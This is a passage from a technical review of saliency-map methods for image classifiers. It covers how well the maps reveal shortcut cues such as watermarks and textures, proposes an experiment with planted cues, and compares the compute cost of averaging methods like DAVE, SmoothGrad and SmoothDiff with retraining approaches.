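Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how far a saliency map depends on what the network learned about a cue. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help to distinguish them. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their ranking score (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing) was 92 on pictures with the same watermark pattern but fell to 79 when the watermark no longer went with the class.

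The maps barely reflected this. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received roughly twice the average weight when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Its presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the saliency method, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Watermarks that varied in position gave similar results.

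Multiplying by the image is part of the cause. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colours coded in reverse, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed essentially the same, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less weight than the same area without a watermark. Gradient SHAP is the closest of the tested methods to DAVE, because it averages gradients over many altered inputs and multiplies by pixel differences. Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, transformation averaging or a vision transformer.

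Their conclusion that the maps are largely independent of the model is slightly too strong. Networks trained without watermarks scored 90 on clean pictures but 87 when half the pictures had a watermark. The watermark therefore affected their output, even if it was useless for the task, and a faithful map could mark it.

A map can also reveal a cue without showing how much the network relies on it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell zebras from horses on picture sets with a growing share of watermarked images. As that share rose beyond 25%, the watermark's average rank among 12 parts of the image improved only from 2.3 to 1.5, while the change in accuracy that measured the networks' dependence on it grew from 3.6% to 50%.

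### Textures and frequency shortcuts

Some cues have no clear outline. A photograph, like a saliency map, can be treated as a sum of waves, and a network may recognise the picture from only a few of them. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for the set of about 5% of frequencies that best preserved each ImageNet class and removed the rest. For some classes, the network still recognised many of the filtered pictures. Both convolutional networks and transformers had these frequency shortcuts, most of which corresponded to textures. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) describes a network that confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

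Wang and colleagues note that these shortcuts are hard to find by looking at pictures. The shortcuts would also be hard to find with a saliency map, which could mark the clothes with a smooth patch of colour but would not show whether the stripes or the shape of the sleeve mattered.

Noise averaging can preserve fine textures, because it smooths rapid changes in saliency as pixel brightness varies, not fine patterns across the picture. It can hide the stripes when the network's response to them is strongly curved, as in the example of the oscillating pixel, or when the noise is strong enough to obscure them.

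### An experiment with three cues

No published study appears to have tested maps averaged over shifts, flips or rotations, including DAVE's, against a planted cue. The missing experiment would not be complicated:

1. Take photographs of animals and label them A or B at random, so that the animal itself is no help. Add a cue that determines the label.
2. Train one ViT-B/16 for each kind of cue, without random crops or flips.
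3. Swap the cues in test pictures and check that the predicted label follows, using the 85% threshold of Adebayo and colleagues.
4. Compute the plain gradient, then average it separately over noise, shifts, flips and rotations, with 50 copies each. Repeat this with DAVE's modified gradient, before multiplying by the image.
5. Measure the share of absolute weight on the cue and the strength of the patch grid, before and after each kind of averaging.

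A control network could be trained to tell real classes apart on pictures with the same cues added at random. Its saliency maps would show how much weight the cues attract just because they are conspicuous.

The first cue is a white square, 8 by 8 pixels, near the bottom-left corner in pictures with label A. Pictures with label B have the same square somewhere else, so the network has to use its position. The second is a coloured square that moves with the animal, red for A and blue for B. The third is a faint pattern of stripes over the animal, vertical for A and horizontal for B. The stripes repeat every four pixels, with a random starting point.

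The stripes need the most care. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that ResNet-50 networks trained on textures relied mainly on a few low frequencies, although higher ones predicted the label better. Using the same stripes in two directions prevents the network from telling them apart by overall brightness.

The mathematics suggests these outcomes:

| Cue | Noise | Shifts up to 22 pixels | Flips | Rotations up to 20° |
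|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square near the corner | Kept | Almost lost | About half lost | Mostly lost |
| Square on the animal | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Fine stripes on the animal | Kept, unless the noise drowns them | Kept | Kept | Weakened |

If the network responds to the corner square through a weighted sum, averaging over all the shifts leaves (8/45)², or about 3%, of the weight on the square. A trained network might instead stop responding once the square has moved away, in which case most copies would contribute nothing and the cue would fade instead of spreading. Rotation weakens the stripes because it requires interpolation. Halfway between two pixels, interpolation reduces the contrast of a four-pixel pattern to 71%, and rotating the map back can reduce it again, to about half.

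The result for the corner square matters most, because the square, like the patch grid, is fixed to the frame. If shift averaging removed the grid but left the square, the examples based on linear classifiers would be a poor guide to trained transformers. If it removed both, the network could have relied on a mark in the corner even when the map was clean.

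## What averaging costs in compute, and ways to avoid it

A plain gradient map needs one forward pass, which computes the class score, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Averaging repeats both for every altered copy. Adding noise, shifting the picture and moving the map back add little computation, so a map averaged over 50 copies needs about as much computation as 50 plain gradient maps.

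### The bill for 10,000 photographs

Suppose a company wants maps for 10,000 photographs, and its computer takes 20 milliseconds for one forward and backward pass. The last column below gives the typical distance between the averaged map and its limit, as a share of the typical spread between single maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) would call this the distance between the empirical and the expected explanation.

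| Copies per map | Forward and backward passes | Time | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 of each | 3 min 20 s | 100% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 33 min | 32% |
| 50 | 500,000 | 2 h 47 min | 14% |
| 200 | 2 million | 11 h 7 min | 7% |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 11.6 days | 1.4% |

Going from 50 copies to 5,000 multiplies the work by 100 but makes the error only ten times smaller. Most researchers stop at about 50, as Bacha and George did after comparing maps made with different numbers of copies.

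A graphics processor can run many altered copies of an image together as a batch. One 224-pixel image leaves much of a large processor idle, so a batch of 50 copies may take far less than 50 times as long as a single image. This shortens the wait for someone who wants to look at one map, but it does not reduce the total work. With 10,000 photographs to process, the plain gradient could also fill the processor by running 50 different photographs at a time, so averaging would again take about 50 times as long.

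Batching also takes memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the layers for every copy. Processing 50 copies at once takes roughly 50 times as much memory as processing one. A computer with less memory can process the copies one by one and keep only a running total, as in DAVE's algorithm.

### DAVE's scores settle before its maps do

Wróbel and colleagues compare the cost of DAVE with that of other methods by how it grows, not in seconds.

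| Method | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, Chefer-LRP | Constant | √layers |
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LeGrad, AttnLRP | Proportional to the number of steps | √layers |
| DAVE | Proportional to the number of copies | √layers |

Growth rates leave out constant factors, so a method with two steps and one with fifty can appear in the same row. The square root in the memory column is typical of software that stores only some layers' results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but adds roughly one forward pass per copy.

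DAVE's evaluation scores stopped improving after 50 copies, but its maps were still changing. Using 6,000 ImageNet photographs and three transformers, Wróbel and colleagues measured how far each new copy moved the running average, summed over the whole map. After about 100 copies, this sum was around 1.

The random error that remains in the average is about ten times larger than the change from adding the 100th copy. That copy counts for only a hundredth of the average, so if adding it moves the average by 1, a single map typically differs from the average by about 100. The random error of the average is then about 100/√100 = 10.

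The scores can settle after fewer copies because they sum weight over large areas. In the grid test, each quarter contains 12,544 pixels, and random errors in single pixels mostly cancel in the sum. Fifty copies may therefore be enough to tell which quarter has the most weight, but too few to rank individual pixels.

Users can estimate the error for their own photograph without extra passes by splitting the 50 copies into two sets of 25, averaging the maps from each set and comparing the two averages. The random error of the full average is typically half the difference between them.

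### Why SmoothGrad looks faster than one gradient

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues includes the mean time per map, mostly averaged over eight networks on a single graphics processor. These are some of the results:

| Method | Time per map (ms) |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 |
| Input times gradient | 22.1 |
| Plain gradient | 31.9 |
| VarGrad | 40.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 479.6 |
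| RISE | 669.9 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 |

The reported times would make SmoothGrad a third faster than computing one plain gradient. They can't reflect the amount of computation, because every SmoothGrad map requires at least one such gradient. Nishankar and colleagues do not report how many noisy copies they used or how they measured the times. With Captum's default of five copies, SmoothGrad would need five times as many passes as the plain gradient. Batching could bring the two times close together, but it cannot explain why SmoothGrad is faster.

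Other rows have the same problem. Input times gradient needs the same passes as the plain gradient plus one quick multiplication, yet it took almost 10 ms less. VarGrad and SmoothGrad both compute gradients of noisy copies and differ only in how they combine them, yet VarGrad took nearly twice as long. Something other than the passes must account for much of these times. It could be the time needed to start up the processor, if the software ran the plain gradient first, but this is a guess.

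The timing for Integrated Gradients is a better guide to how long 50 gradients take. If Nishankar and colleagues kept Captum's default of 50 steps, each step took 9.6 ms. At that speed, 10,000 maps with 50 gradients each would take 1 hour and 20 minutes, about half the time in the example above. Differences of 10 or 20 ms do not affect the benchmark's broader finding that occlusion, which covers one part of the picture after another, is far slower than gradient methods.

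### Averaging inside the network

Noise changes a gradient only through the network's non-linear layers. A linear layer has the same derivative for every noisy copy of the input, so it needs no averaging. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) use this to approximate SmoothGrad in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. Their method, SmoothDiff, splits the average gradient into parts that belong to different layers and averages only at the non-linear ones.

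A ReLU unit, for example, has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is 0.5 before noise is added, and the noise that reaches the unit has a standard deviation of 1, the input is positive in about 69% of copies, so the average slope is about 0.69. A backward pass can use 0.69 directly instead of averaging the slopes from many copies.

Averaging each layer separately can give the wrong average slope when layers vary together. Suppose a signal passes through two ReLU units, each open in half of the copies. If both are open in the same copies, the signal gets through in half of them, and the true average slope is 0.5. Multiplying the separate averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one is open exactly when the other is closed, the true average is 0, but the product is still 0.25.

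Hill and colleagues report that SmoothDiff is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. For a user who now averages 50 copies, the speedup is at most about 50 times, because a gradient map needs at least about one forward and one backward pass. A larger speedup has to come from comparing SmoothDiff with SmoothGrad at many more copies, where SmoothGrad's random error is also lower.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) introduces a related method for convolutional networks and transformers. It uses a formula to soften units that switch abruptly between open and closed, which also avoids repeated noisy passes. Combining it with SmoothGrad brought further benefits, so softening alone did not provide all the benefits of averaging.

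These shortcuts target the grain, not the patch grid. Their backward pass still ends with multiplication by Eᵀ, which puts the same templates into every patch. Averaging over shifts is harder inside the network because a shift by part of a patch changes the contents of nearly every token.

### Sixteen planned shifts

Choosing the shifts carefully could reduce the number of copies. The 16 shifts from 0 to 15 pixels cancel a 16-pixel stripe better than DAVE's 50 random shifts. Wróbel and colleagues leave more efficient sampling to future work.

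The same 16 copies can handle both directions. One scheme moves copy s right by s pixels and down by 5s pixels, wrapping to 0 after 15. The first five shifts are (0, 0), (1, 5), (2, 10), (3, 15) and (4, 4). Every horizontal and every vertical shift from 0 to 15 occurs exactly once, so all repeating horizontal and vertical stripes cancel. Some diagonal patterns remain. Any texture inside a 16 by 16 patch is a sum of 256 waves, including a constant one, and this scheme cancels 240 of them.

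| Shifts | Copies | 16-pixel stripe that remains | Share of weight left on one decisive pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 22 pixels | 50 | About 15% | Usually 0 |
| Planned, 0 to 15 pixels | 16 | 0% | 6% |
| Every combination from 0 to 15 | 256 | 0% | 0.4% |

The planned shifts also preserve more of the evidence tied to one place in the frame, because they spread it over fewer pixels and always include the unshifted image. To average over noise as well, a user could run the 16 shifts three times with new noise for every copy, making 48 copies in total, about as many as DAVE uses.

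These figures assume a strictly fixed grid, so in a real transformer some of the patch artefact would remain after averaging. This would be easy to test on measured maps, since only the list of shifts would have to change.

### Paying once, in training

Another option is to train a network whose plain gradient is already clean. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this with smooth activations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a blur inside the network.

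Adversarial training searches for the small change to each batch of pictures that raises the training error most, then trains the network on the changed pictures. Bhusal and colleagues used 40 search steps per batch for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and 20 for Imagenette. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training takes about 41 or 21 times as many passes as usual. With 20 extra passes per picture in each round, 50 rounds through the training data would add 1,000 passes per picture, as many as it takes to make 20 maps, each averaged over 50 copies.

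The blur acts on the feature maps after the first block of layers. The network smooths each map, mixes the smoothed maps using learned weights and adds the result to the originals. Bhusal and colleagues motivate this with a proof that, in a single-layer network, the more sharply the score curves, the more its gradient can change when the image changes.

The table compares an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one with the blur added, in that order. All the map scores are for the plain gradient.

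| | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Concentration of the map (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Change in the map relative to change in the output (lower is steadier) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to input noise. But they changed more relative to the network's output, and the blur only partly reversed this. The ordinary network still has the best value in the third row on all three datasets.

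Adding the blur to adversarial training raised the plain gradient's score on ROAD, a pixel-removal test where higher is better, by 0.02 on FashionMNIST, 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on Imagenette. Smoother maps may account for some of the rise, since Song and colleagues found that blurring a finished map nearly always improves its ROAD score. For Integrated Gradients on FashionMNIST, the blur lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.28.

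Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, which tested the maps' plausibility but not their faithfulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. Shown the three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the network with the blur as the easiest to understand.

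All of these networks are convolutional. In a vision transformer, a blur after the first layers would mix neighbouring tokens and might soften the steps between patches, but it would not change the templates, because the gradient would still pass through Eᵀ afterwards.

Jiao and colleagues fine-tune existing transformers so that the evidence for a class moves with the picture. Their method works as follows:

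1. Divide a training picture into 16 regions. Add them one at a time to a blank image, each time choosing the region that best supports the predicted class, until the network's output for that class reaches 0.7.
2. Flip the picture and the list of chosen regions.
3. Train the network to rank the flipped regions first, in the same order, and to reach the same threshold with them.
4. Skip steps 2 and 3 for pictures that the network misclassifies, is unsure about or recognises only from a large area.

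The extra training step runs once every 20 updates. On one A100 GPU, one epoch on ImageNet with ViT-B took 5.4 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Without parallel processing, it took 11.6 hours. Two epochs were enough, for a total of 10.8 hours. At 20 ms for each pair of passes, about 39,000 maps could be computed in the same time, each averaged over 50 copies.

On ViT-B/16 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between the chosen regions before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, which is still far from full agreement. Accuracy fell only from 93.60% to 93.32%, and deleting the chosen regions reduced the network's confidence faster than before.

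A gradient-based map of the same network barely benefited. On the full ImageNet, the share of that map's weight inside the object's box rose from 74.0% to 75.0%, and its peak fell inside the box slightly less often. The training compares regions that average about 12 patches each, so it does not directly train the network to remove a texture within each patch. Jiao and colleagues did not measure the patch grid.

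Even if retraining makes averaging unnecessary, the new map explains a different network. On Imagenette, Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network classified 96.3% of the test pictures correctly and the one with the blur 66.6%, so the two must disagree on at least 29.7% of them. Jiao and colleagues' network keeps nearly all its accuracy, but their training is meant to change which evidence it uses. A developer building a classifier may welcome that change. It doesn't help an auditor who suspects that a hospital's current network relies on a tag in the corner of its scans, because a clean map from a retrained version would not show whether the tag affected the diagnoses already made.
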